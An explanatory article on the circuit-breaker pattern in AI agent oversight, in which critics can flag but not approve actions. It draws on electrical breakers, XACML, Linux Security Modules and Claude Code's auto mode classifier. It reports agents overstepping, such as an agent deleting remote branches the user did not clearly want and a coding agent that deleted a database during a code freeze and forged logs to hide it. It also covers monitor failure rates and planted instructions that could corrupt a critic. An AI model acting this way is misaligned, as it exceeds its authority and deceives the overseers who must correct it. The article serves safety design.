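# Critics that can flag but not approve: the circuit-breaker pattern in AI oversight

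## Agents, critics, judges and circuit breakers

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Some of those actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a second system to check what the agent does. In the circuit-breaker pattern, one or more critics do this checking. A critic is a separate evaluator that examines the agent's proposed or completed actions and can report a concern. Reports that meet a preset rule stop the agent automatically. A critic cannot permit an action, clear another critic's report or restart the agent, because those decisions are reserved for a person or a permission rule set in advance. The pattern combines ideas from electrical engineering, software reliability and AI safety research, and no single paper appears to have introduced it.

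Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log of agents that went further than their users wanted, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code repository, some on a programmer's own machine (local) and some on a server that the team shares (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. Anthropic thinks a safeguard should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

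### From a request to an action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as deleting a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools with their descriptions and parameters. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with particular parameters. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model responds with a message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

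In the branch case, the model first requests a command that lists the remote branches. The harness runs it and appends the list, and the model then requests the delete. A critic can prevent the deletion if it examines this request before the harness runs it. If it reads the record afterwards, it can only report the deletion and stop the agent's next action.

A permission allows the harness to execute a call. It can be a person's decision about one command or a standing rule, for example that the agent may read any file in the project without asking. Codex describes its permissions in the prompt, but a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach, enforces them. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A critic can have the same gap. If it is shown only shell commands, it will miss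 a branch deletion made through a connected repository service.

### Three ways to check the delete

Suppose the harness pauses and shows the delete command to the user. The user can approve it, refuse it, or answer the question the agent should have asked, which is which branches to delete. No automated evaluator can answer that question for the user, because only the user knows what they meant. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop looking closely at them. Most of those commands may well have deserved approval, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that a dangerous command arrives in the middle of a long run of harmless ones.

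A judge is an evaluator that can approve an action as well as refuse it. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier as a judge in place of the human approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this mode as the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The harness runs the delete without prompting the user if the judge allows it, and does not run it if the judge refuses.

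A critic can flag an action but cannot approve one. A flag is a recorded statement of a specific concern about a specific action, such as "This command deletes branches on the shared server, and the user did not mention the server." A rule fixed in advance determines what happens next. If the rule requires only one flag of this kind, the flag causes a trip, which is an automatic stop. The trip may be a hold, which suspends the deletion while the agent continues with other work. An authoriser, meaning the person or fixed permission rule with the power to permit actions, then determines whether the deletion may go ahead.

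If the critic finds nothing wrong, it still can't approve the delete, which needs permission from the same source as it would without a critic. The same model, with almost the same instructions, could be a judge in one system and a critic in another, depending on what the harness does with a clean result.

Either kind of evaluator can err in two directions. A miss is a harmful action that no flag stopped, such as a delete that erases a colleague's unfinished work from the server. A false trip is a harmless action that was stopped, such as deleting remote branches that the user did want gone. Anthropic measures the corresponding errors of its classifier as a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false-positive rate, the share of benign actions it blocks. Benign actions usually far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false-positive rate can cause repeated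 interruptions. A critic that wrongly stopped one harmless call in a hundred would interrupt a task of 300 harmless calls about three times.

### The electrical breaker

The name "circuit breaker" comes from house wiring. Doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat it produces, and fuses prevented fires by burning out before the wiring got too hot. Michael Nygard, who applied the idea to software in his book *Release It!* (2007), saw two flaws in fuses. A household could run out of them, and American household fuses were about as wide as a copper penny, so people put copper discs in their place, which kept the power on but removed the protection. DevPath's online course *Circuit Breaker*, which follows Nygard's chapter closely, recounts the same flaws.

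A circuit breaker interrupts the current as a fuse does, but a person can switch it back on. In a common design, an electromagnet releases a latch at once when the current jumps to several times the breaker's rated value, while a strip of two metals bends and releases the latch when a smaller overload persists. Most breakers will trip even if someone holds the lever in the "on" position, so a person cannot override them while the current is too high.

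Switching the power back on is a separate decision from cutting it. Under the US workplace rule that FindLaw reproduces, nobody may manually re-energise a circuit after a trip until someone has determined that the circuit and its equipment are safe. The rule also prohibits repeated reclosing, and a neighbouring provision restricts even temporary changes to the overcurrent protection, which would cover the copper disc. No examination is necessary if the circuit's design makes clear that an overload rather than a fault caused the trip. In a letter interpreting the rule, the US workplace safety regulator OSHA (2001) explained that an unqualified employee could then reset the breaker once, if doing so did not expose them to live parts above 50 volts. If it trips again, a qualified person must examine and repair the circuit before anyone restores the power.

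### The software breaker

Software engineers use the circuit-breaker pattern to protect a program that depends on another program, usually on a different machine. A call to the other program may fail, or hang until it times out. When many callers wait on one unresponsive program, they can exhaust their own resources and fail too. Engineers therefore wrap the call in a small component that counts failures. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) credits Nygard's book with popularising the pattern, though Brooker (2022) notes that it is unclear whether the pattern originated there.

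As in an electrical circuit, a closed breaker lets every call through. In Fowler's example code, a call that takes longer than a hundredth of a second counts as a failure, and a successful call resets the failure count to zero. When the count reaches five, the breaker opens. It then returns an error immediately without attempting the call, so the caller doesn't have to wait and the struggling supplier has less load.

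Fowler's simplest breaker stays open until something outside it resets it, which he considers reasonable for breakers in buildings. For software he adds a third state, half-open. The breaker enters this state once a tenth of a second has passed since the last failure, and the next call goes through as a trial. If the trial succeeds, the breaker sets its failure count to zero and closes. If the trial fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

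Real systems use more refined triggers. Fowler suggests tripping on a failure rate, say 50%, or setting separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only the failures within a given period, and its waiting time is meant to let the system fix the underlying problem. Nygard, quoted in Romain's *Circuit Breaker*, wants operations staff to be able to trip or reset the breaker directly, and he treats frequent changes of state as an early sign of trouble elsewhere.

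Brooker objects that circuit breakers can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Modern distributed systems often fail only partially, serving some customers while others get errors. The caller does not know enough about the service's internals to tell which requests would still succeed, so a breaker that opens in response to the errors also blocks healthy requests. Similarly, stopping all of an agent's work over one doubtful delete would halt plenty of harmless work, which is a reason to hold only that delete when the rest of the task does not depend on it.

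### What carries over to agents

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers too. US markets halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the investor-education site Investor.gov. These devices have little in common physically, but each responds to a narrow trigger (a current, a count of failures or a fall in an index) and can only interrupt. The restart comes after someone inspects the wiring or, on an exchange, after a fixed period, and doesn't depend on the detector finding that all is well.

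The comparison between critics and circuit breakers is weakest on the narrowness of the trigger. A breaker's electromagnet responds to a physical quantity, whereas a critic has to interpret a sentence like "clean up old branches". Written rules can narrow the task. For example, Claude Code's default rules, in an extract that Willison published, list deleting remote branches as a destructive operation. A critic can recognise such a command fairly easily, but it still has to judge whether the user asked for it, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

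Unlike the other devices, the self-resetting software breaker restarts without an outside decision. It controls when the trial runs, checks the result and closes itself. This is defensible for a remote call, because a failed trial produces only one more error message, and a successful one is good evidence that the supplier has recovered. Neither reason applies to the branch deletion. The trial itself would do the harm by deleting the branches, and because the command would run without error, the breaker would count it as a success and close.

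Power companies face a version of this problem with the automatic reclosers on many of their lines. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* describes how a recloser waits for a preset time after a trip and then restores the current. If the fault persists, the recloser opens again, and it repeats the sequence a fixed number of times before locking out. Regulations require power companies to disable reclosing before crews work on live high-voltage lines, because a retry at the wrong moment could burn or electrocute someone.

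Practitioners who apply the three states to AI agents do not always distinguish these cases. The Agentic Stack's *The Agentic Circuit Breaker*, a newsletter article that offers design advice without test results, suggests that a half-open agent might retry once, switch to a safer tool or continue in draft-only mode. A retry is harmless enough for a failed search but not for a deletion, where only draft-only mode follows the older principle. In that mode, the agent could list the branches it proposes to delete and leave the deletion to someone with the authority to order it.

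### Another technique with the same name

In AI safety research, "circuit breakers" can also mean a way of training a model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) altered the internal representations of language models, which are the patterns of numbers a model computes while producing its output. They wanted the model to become incoherent whenever it began to produce harmful text, regardless of the trick used to elicit it.

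The method starts with a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy that training can adjust. It uses one set of examples that evoke harmful processes, $x_s$, and one set of harmless examples to preserve, $x_r$. Writing $r_0$ for the representations in the frozen copy and $r$ for those in the adjusted one, training minimises

$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_0(x_s), r(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r)\rVert_2$$

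The first term pushes the representations of harmful examples away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so pushing further does not reduce the loss. The second term penalises any change in the representations of harmless examples. Over training, the weight $c_s$ starts high and falls by half, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value.

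On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, barely changed, going from 8.05 to 8.00.

This technique uses no separate evaluator, produces no flag for anyone to read, and leaves no stopped agent for a person to restart. It also addresses a different danger. Zou and colleagues trained against outputs that are harmful in themselves, whereas a command to delete branches is routine in programming, and whether it does harm depends on what the user meant.

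## What a critic is allowed to do

A critic's authority comes down to one rule about sets of actions. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the authoriser permits, and let $F_1, \dots, F_n$ be the sets of actions that the $n$ critics have flagged. The agent may carry out only the actions in

$$A = P \setminus (F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_n)$$

These are the permitted actions that no critic has flagged. A flagged action stays outside $A$ until the authoriser resets it.

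An action here means one exact request, such as "pay £4,800 to the account ending 7731 against invoice 218". If the agent changes the amount or splits the payment in two, the old flag does not cover the new requests, so the critics have to examine those too.

### What follows from the rule

Adding a critic never enlarges the set of allowed actions $A$, because it can only remove the actions that the new critic flags, leaving $A \setminus F_{n+1}$. Adding a critic also can't enlarge the set if the system requires a fixed number of flags, such as two, to stop an action, but it can under majority voting. Two flags are a majority of three critics, but a majority of five takes three. If two critics that never flag anything join the original three, an action flagged by only two critics is no longer stopped.

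The rule also limits what an attacker gains by corrupting a critic, for instance with instructions hidden in an invoice that the critic reads. The attacker controls only that critic's set $F_i$. If the critic flags nothing, the permission rule and the other critics still apply, as if that critic were absent. If it flags everything, the agent stops.

A subtler problem is that a corrupted critic could influence the agent's choice among permitted actions by flagging selectively. For example, it could steer the agent towards one supplier by flagging all the others. It still could not get the agent to make a payment outside $P$, and the authoriser would see an odd run of flags.

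Both results assume that nobody changes $P$ because the critics are there.

### One payment, three critics

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The permission rule allows payments of up to £5,000 to any supplier on an approved list. An invoice critic compares the amount with the purchase order, and an account critic compares the bank details with those the company used before. A source critic checks whether the instruction to pay came from staff or from text the agent happened to read. A flag from any one critic holds the payment.

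| Request | Permission rule | Invoice critic | Account critic | Source critic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200 to the supplier's usual account | Permits | No flag | No flag | No flag | The payment goes out |
| £7,000 to the usual account | Does not permit (over the limit) | No flag | No flag | No flag | The payment does not go out |
| £4,800 to a new account | Permits | No flag | Flag: "The bank details changed two days ago, by email" | No flag (a member of staff asked for the payment) | Hold |
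| The same £4,800, after the finance manager phones the supplier on its old number | Permits | No flag | The flag stays on record | No flag | The manager resets the hold and the payment goes out |

None of the three critics flags the £7,000 payment, but it still does not go out because it lacks a permission that none of them can grant.

The account critic has flagged the £4,800 payment, and the source critic has correctly found that a member of staff asked for it. The source critic might also find an email announcing the supplier's new bank and treat it as explaining the change. If it could clear the account critic's flag on that basis, the payment would go out. But someone committing invoice fraud would send exactly that email, and checking who asked for the payment gives no evidence about who owns the account.

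The set notation gives the general reason. Suppose critics could clear flags, and let $C$ be the set of actions they have cleared. The allowed set becomes

$$A = P \setminus \big((F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \setminus C\big)$$

Any action a critic adds to $C$ returns to the allowed set, provided it is in $P$. Adding a critic can therefore expand what the agent may do, and a corrupted critic can cancel every flag the others raise. An attacker would need to deceive only the critic with this power that is easiest to fool. The source critic's findings are still useful, but they should go to the finance manager as evidence. The drawback is that a mistaken flag delays a legitimate payment until the manager has time to review it.

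### Deny-overrides in XACML

Access-control engineers have used this kind of rule for years. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is the industry body OASIS's standard for writing rules about who may do what to which resource. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the enforcement point, which guards the resource and acts on the decision.

Evaluating a rule can produce Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule does not match the request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented an answer). A combining algorithm merges the results of several rules. To express the payment system in XACML, a designer would write the £5,000 limit as a rule whose only effect is Permit, and each critic as a rule whose only effect is Deny. A critic that finds nothing wrong then returns NotApplicable, which is different from Permit. The algorithm called deny-overrides would combine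 them as follows:

1. If any rule returns Deny, the result is Deny. The account critic's objection therefore decides the £4,800 payment, whatever the other rules return and in whatever order the algorithm reads them.
2. If no rule returns Deny, but an error affected a rule that might have done so, the result is Indeterminate, even if another rule returned Permit.
3. If no critic has objected or failed, a Permit from the limit rule makes the result Permit.
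4. If the limit rule does not match either, as with the £7,000 payment, the result is NotApplicable.

The enforcement point determines what happens next. The standard describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows access only on a Permit, and a permit-biased one, which refuses access only on a Deny. A permit-biased enforcement point would let the £7,000 payment go out because NotApplicable is not a Deny. It would also let through a payment that the account critic could not examine because its server was down. The rule for critics therefore needs both deny-overrides and a deny-biased enforcement point.

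Two other XACML algorithms have confusingly similar names. Permit-unless-deny returns Permit whenever no rule denies, so the £7,000 would go out if none of the three critics flagged it. Deny-unless-permit, despite its stricter-sounding name, lets a single Permit override any number of Denies, so one rule can clear another's flag. XACML also lets a designer give a critic's rule the effect Permit, so the restriction on critics has to come from how people write the policy.

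XACML's treatment of errors exposes a gap in the set notation. A critic that crashes has an empty set $F_i$, just like one that examined the payment and found nothing. Designers can close the gap by requiring a receipt from each critic to confirm that it has examined the action. If $E_i$ is the set of actions that critic $i$ has examined, the rule becomes

$$A = (P \cap E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_n) \setminus (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n)$$

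An action needs a receipt, but a receipt alone is never enough, because it cannot admit an action from outside $P$. Adding a critic still cannot enlarge $A$. But one broken critic now stops all of the agent's work.

### Linux Security Modules

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, controls programs' access to files and devices. Its ordinary checks depend largely on the permissions a file's owner sets. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes a framework that lets administrators load a module that adds stricter rules. The kernel calls this module just before sensitive operations, at points known as hooks.

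For example, when a program requests a new directory, the kernel first runs its own checks. If one fails, the kernel returns an error without calling the module. If they all pass, the kernel calls a hook with the parent directory, the new name and the requested permissions. If the module returns an error, the kernel returns it to the program and does not create the directory. Otherwise the kernel creates the directory and calls a second hook, which lets the module update its own records but cannot change the outcome.

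The module can therefore refuse what the kernel was about to grant, but it has no opportunity to overrule the kernel's refusals. The kernel's checks correspond to $P$ and the module's refusals to $F$.

The hook also runs after the kernel has translated the program's request into the internal object it is about to use, so nobody can swap the object between the check and the action. A payment system should likewise show its critics the exact request it will send to the bank, because an agent's summary might differ from it.

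The reasons for this design were mostly practical. Most of the security projects the framework had to serve needed only to restrict access further. The kernel also abandons many requests early when it detects an error, so letting modules override refusals would have required many more hooks. Wright and colleagues offer no general proof that restrictive modules are safer.

There were exceptions from the start. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, required the framework to support an existing feature called capabilities, which grants certain programs access that the ordinary checks would deny. Wright and colleagues therefore included some permissive hooks, which can let a module override a failed check, such as the ownership check on a file. They limited these hooks to places where the kernel already consulted its capabilities function.

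The 2002 framework kept modules from overturning most of the kernel's refusals, but it did not stop one module from overturning another's. It recognised only one module, so a second had to attach itself to the first. The first module controlled when the second ran and how their answers were combined, so it could ignore a refusal by the second.

Some developers had wanted "authoritative" hooks, which could allow actions the kernel would refuse as well as refuse actions it would allow. Casey Schaufler favoured them in 2001, but in *Authoritative hooks* (2022), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, he wrote that they would have made it impossible to stack modules. If one module allowed an action and another refused it, somebody would have had to rank the modules. Purely restrictive modules avoid this problem because any refusal can stand.

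*New BPF map and BTF security LSM hooks* (Nakryiko, 2023) raised the idea again. It proposed hooks that could override the kernel's default check on who may use BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. LWN's *Unprivileged BPF and authoritative security hooks* reports that Schaufler was now unsympathetic. Paul Moore, another kernel developer, said that changing the framework's core behaviour to get around a different access-control mechanism was "a non-starter".

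### Recording, tripping and choosing

Three powers are easy to confuse when describing what a critic does. The first is to record a concern, as the account critic does when it writes that the bank details have changed. The second is to trigger a stop through a fixed rule, such as one the company sets in advance to hold any payment above £500 if the bank details have changed. The third is to weigh a particular case and decide whether to stop it.

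A critic in this pattern can flag an action but cannot approve one. Its flag stops the action only through a rule, which people wrote and can change without changing the critic.

A critic is not allowed to choose whether to stop an action, even though stopping is usually the safe direction, because it could also choose not to stop. Suppose the account critic notices the new bank details, reasons that the supplier needs the money before the weekend, and lets the payment go through. It has then made a decision that belongs to the finance manager. Under a fixed rule, the critic records the change, and that record triggers the hold.

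When a single flag always causes a stop, recording a concern is almost the same as choosing to stop. A language model that can predict the stop may not flag a concern it rates as minor, and no rule about flags can act on a concern that was never flagged. Narrow questions reduce this problem. "Do these bank details match the previous payment?" leaves less room for discretion than "Should this payment stop?", but many concerns cannot be reduced to a factual question.

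A critic has only the first power over an action that has already run. The second hook in the Linux example has the same limit because it runs after the kernel has created the directory.

### Why ordinary code should carry out the stop

Language models may be the only practical critics for some questions, such as what a user meant by an ambiguous request. But once a critic has written a flag, stopping the action requires no further interpretation. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness can look up the flag, apply the rule and block the action, such as a payment.

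The alternative is to tell the agent's model about the flag and ask it to stop. The model might comply, but it might also decide that the critic was mistaken, or follow an instruction in the supplier's email to ignore warnings. Code that only checks for a flag never reads the email. It also responds to a flag the same way every time, so engineers can test it before the agent handles any money.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this arrangement in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They argue that training a model to behave well cannot be enough when it can run code, send messages and change databases. Instead, they say, the harness should enforce safety from outside the model, handling every interaction between the model and the world and refusing unknown actions by default. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze,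 when programmers are not supposed to change the system, and then created false logs to hide the deletion. A permission rule in the harness can block the delete command, which an instruction alone leaves available.

Ng and colleagues also surveyed 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and partly mitigated 11. Only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, seemed to them to stem mainly from the model's internal goals. They made these judgements in hindsight, and they present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern without claiming to prove causation in each case. The harness they imagine includes input filters, sandboxes and output filters as well as stops, so the 40 cases cannot be credited to stops alone. The survey also does not measure how much legitimate work the same safeguards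 would have blocked.

They also claim formally that several monitors running together enforce all of their separate safety properties if no two monitors observe the same kinds of event. When monitors share events, the proof needs extra assumptions, and verification can become exponentially harder in the general case. Critics often share events, as in the payment example, where all three read the same request. The simpler rule for $A$ still holds for them, since each critic can only remove actions and none can restore what another has removed. This rule is a weaker guarantee, because it ensures that the agent carries out no flagged action without a reset, but not that the critics flag the right actions.

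*Bounded Loops* (2026) reaches a similar position from the study of contracts between software components. It assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so it calls for a judge that the agent cannot reach. For a payment system, this would mean keeping the stopping code and the bank credentials on a machine that the agent cannot modify. The paper also points out that the checking code is hand-written and needs measuring too. A bug in that code could let every flagged payment through.

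*Beyond Content Filtering* describes a proposed "Action Circuit Breaker" for calls between an agent and outside services. It is a deterministic layer, which always gives the same answer to the same request, and it checks each request against an explicit risk policy before execution. The paper presents a minimal prototype design, a simulation of blocked and allowed actions, and a theoretical estimate that the layer would add less than 100 milliseconds per call in typical settings. None of this measures how much harm the layer would prevent in use, which depends on whether the policy is correct and covers the relevant actions. Despite the name, a layer that allows an action because it satisfies the policy is closer to a permission rule than to a critic.

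Some designs use code and a model in sequence. *The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026), an individual proposal with no standing as an internet standard, checks actions against a fixed list of forbidden patterns before a language-model judge evaluates them. The list protects predictably against actions that someone thought to include, but every other decision still depends on the model.

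### When silence works as approval

The main objection to the pattern is that if an action runs unless a critic flags it, a critic that finds nothing wrong has in effect approved it. The £1,200 payment seems to support this, because a single flag would have stopped it and no critic raised one.

The agent's permission to pay came from the company's earlier decision to let it pay listed suppliers up to £5,000, not from the critics' silence. Without the critics, the £1,200 payment would still go out on that authority, and the £7,000 payment still would not.

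This reply is convincing while $P$ is narrow, but it weakens as $P$ grows. LWN reader farnz (2023) described stacked Linux modules as a system in which the user starts out omnipotent, each layer can reject a request, and whatever no layer rejects goes ahead. If $P$ contains every possible action, $A$ is everything the critics did not flag. Critics still cannot add to $P$, but there is nothing left to add, and not flagging an action is enough to allow it. Another LWN reader preferred a model in which a request needs at least one explicit approval and no denials. That brings back a separate permission, though it helps only if whoever gives the approval is selective.

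A short list of permissions can be broader than it looks. In an example from Ng and colleagues, a coding agent may read, write and search files and run tests without asking, but needs a person's approval to delete files or send code to a shared server. Because a test is itself a program, an agent that may write and run tests can run almost any code, including code that deletes files. Their design limits the damage with a sandbox that has no network access and a guard that restricts which directories the agent can write to.

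OASIS warns that some web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, which is dangerous because the same web address can be written in many ways. A rule that recognises one spelling may fail to match another, and the request then goes through. A critic that looks for particular dangerous commands has the same weakness.

The second warning concerns rules of the form "permit unless". Suppose everyone in an engineering department except the secretaries may change the source code. The department then merges with another, where secretaries are called administrative assistants. The assistants gain access to the code, although nobody decided that they should. In the formula, $P$ grew but the exceptions stayed the same. The same could happen to a payment agent whose company acquires another firm and adds all of that firm's suppliers to the approved list.

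The most serious case is when people widen $P$ because the critics exist. The result that adding a critic never enlarges $A$ then no longer applies, because it assumes that $P$ stays fixed. Suppose the agent attempts two harmful payments a month that fall within the narrow permission rule. Both go out without critics, and critics that miss one harmful payment in five reduce the average to 0.4. Reassured, the company raises the limit and drops the approved list, and the number of harmful payments attempted within the rule rises to 20 a month. At the same miss rate, an average of four now go out, twice as many as before the company had critics.

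Widening $P$ multiplies the number of harmful attempts it permits by some factor $k$, and the critics together miss a share $m$ of them. If $km > 1$, more harm gets through than under the old permission with no critics. This assumes that the critics do as well on the new kinds of payment as on the old ones, which may be optimistic. The company could still decide that the time saved is worth the extra losses, but it should do so openly.

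There is constant pressure to widen $P$, partly because people stop reading prompts that appear often. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this "approval fatigue". They also note that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex makes a "full-auto" mode possible because it limits the damage. So people do give agents more freedom when a safeguard is in place. A sandbox justifies this better than a critic does, because it limits even harm that nobody recognises, whereas an action that a critic misses takes full effect.

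Huang and Zhou address approval fatigue with a pattern they call the Approval Gate. It first applies DENY rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally. ALLOW rules then approve low-risk actions automatically, and a person decides the rest. An action that no rule anticipated therefore goes to a person instead of running by default, which answers the objection about silence. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The DENY rules resemble flags that nobody can reset, while the ALLOW rules act as a standing permission.

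The gate works only while the ALLOW list stays selective. Each time a tired user moves another kind of action onto the list, $P$ grows. A model that decides case by case which actions count as low-risk is a judge.

Designers can check for silent approval by asking whether the authoriser would accept $P$ with every critic switched off. If the company would let the agent pay listed suppliers up to £5,000 without any critics, it has authorised those payments itself rather than through the critics' silence. If it would not allow this, it is relying on the critics to decide which payments are acceptable and should hold them to the standard it would set for a judge.

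## Automated reviewers that can approve: Claude Code and Codex

Several companies that sell coding agents now let a second model act as a judge and approve actions in the user's place. Claude Code has auto mode, while Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, each have a feature called Auto-review. Claude Code and Codex also have circuit breakers that stop the agent or call in the user after the judge repeatedly refuses actions.

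### Three tiers of permission in Claude Code

Anthropic published the design of auto mode on 25 March 2026. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without further checks. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow standing rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them afterwards through version control.
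3. A classifier decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The first two tiers correspond to the permitted set $P$, which people fix in advance. The third tier has no such set, so a shell command that reaches it needs only the classifier's approval to run.

Auto mode suspends any standing rule that would let the agent run almost any program, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to cover a whole programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

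Compared with sessions that run without prompts, auto mode only takes permissions away, as a critic would. But for users who read every prompt, it takes over approval decisions they would otherwise make themselves. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement on running without prompts and "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval.

### What the classifier receives

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose so the agent can't argue for an action, for example by claiming the user already agreed to it. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker could plant instructions in a file or web page the agent reads.

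This leaves gaps. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented the identifier. Anthropic accepted these gaps to protect the classifier from planted instructions. Including the agent's prose and the tool outputs had also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

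The engineers also tried giving the classifier the tool calls without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A critic that looks only for dangerous commands would probably also miss fewer dangerous actions and flag more that users had requested. An authoriser could give the missing consent for those actions, but would be interrupted much more often.

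According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks the repository for uncommitted changes and passes the result to the classifier.

A separate probe scans the tool outputs for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text the agent is about to read. The classifier issues similar warnings when it reviews the finished work of a subagent, a helper that the main agent has given a task. Neither warning stops anything. Both resemble a critic's flags, except that they go to the agent instead of tripping the circuit breaker or reaching an authoriser.

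### Rules that consent can override

The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's configuration guide ranks them in four levels:

1. A hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user has said. The built-in rule of this kind covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outside destination.
2. A soft-deny rule blocks an action unless an exception or the user's stated intent clears it. One example is a force push, which can overwrite the history of a branch on a shared server.
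3. An allow rule creates an exception to a soft-deny rule.
4. A specific request from the user clears any remaining soft-deny rule. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

XACML's deny-overrides algorithm would keep all these refusals in force, but auto mode does so only for the hard-deny rules. A developer can even add an allow rule that overrides a soft-deny rule set by their organisation. Anthropic therefore directs administrators to a separate list of deny rules for actions that must never run, which the harness applies before the classifier runs.

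### The two-stage check

For each action in the third tier, the classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer. Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
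| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear the first stage's flags but cannot add any, so it can only increase the number of misses. But it makes the system much easier to use. In a task with 300 harmless calls to the classifier, the first stage alone would block about 25, and the full check about one.

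The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 overeager actions, so a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample would also exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a programmer proposes to merge) as permission for a force push. It could also treat the user's approval of one action as covering the next similar one. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

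These cases give some direct support for separating the power to flag from the power to approve. The classifier's finding that the command was destructive would have made a good flag, and a critic that could only flag would have had to leave the question of consent to the user. But the evidence comes from a handful of actions, and users would also have to respond to flags on many destructive commands they wanted.

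### Changes since March

The classifier's test for consent now appears stricter. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force push. Saying "You can force-push" without naming the branch is not enough. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says it should apply to later ones. The August announcement did not include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much the stricter test helps.

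The user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier should then block pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, the ban can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and removes the message that stated it. A deny rule avoids this problem.

At least one default has become more permissive. The March rules that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode for Claude Code* included a soft-deny rule against pushing directly to a repository's main branch, because doing so bypasses review. Anthropic now allows such pushes by default in the repository where the agent is working, although the classifier still checks what they contain. The published list of blocked actions is also far longer than the March extract. An update can therefore change which actions the classifier approves, even for a user who never edits a setting.

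Willison objected to relying on a model for this protection at all, because its answers can vary. He preferred a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and the network. He also pointed out that the March rules let the agent install packages already listed in a project's files, which could bring in a newly compromised version if the project did not specify exact versions.

Auto mode's default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans.

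### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block, then continues the task. The user sees a notification and can approve a retry later. The block works much like a hold, so a mistaken refusal usually requires one retry instead of ending the session.

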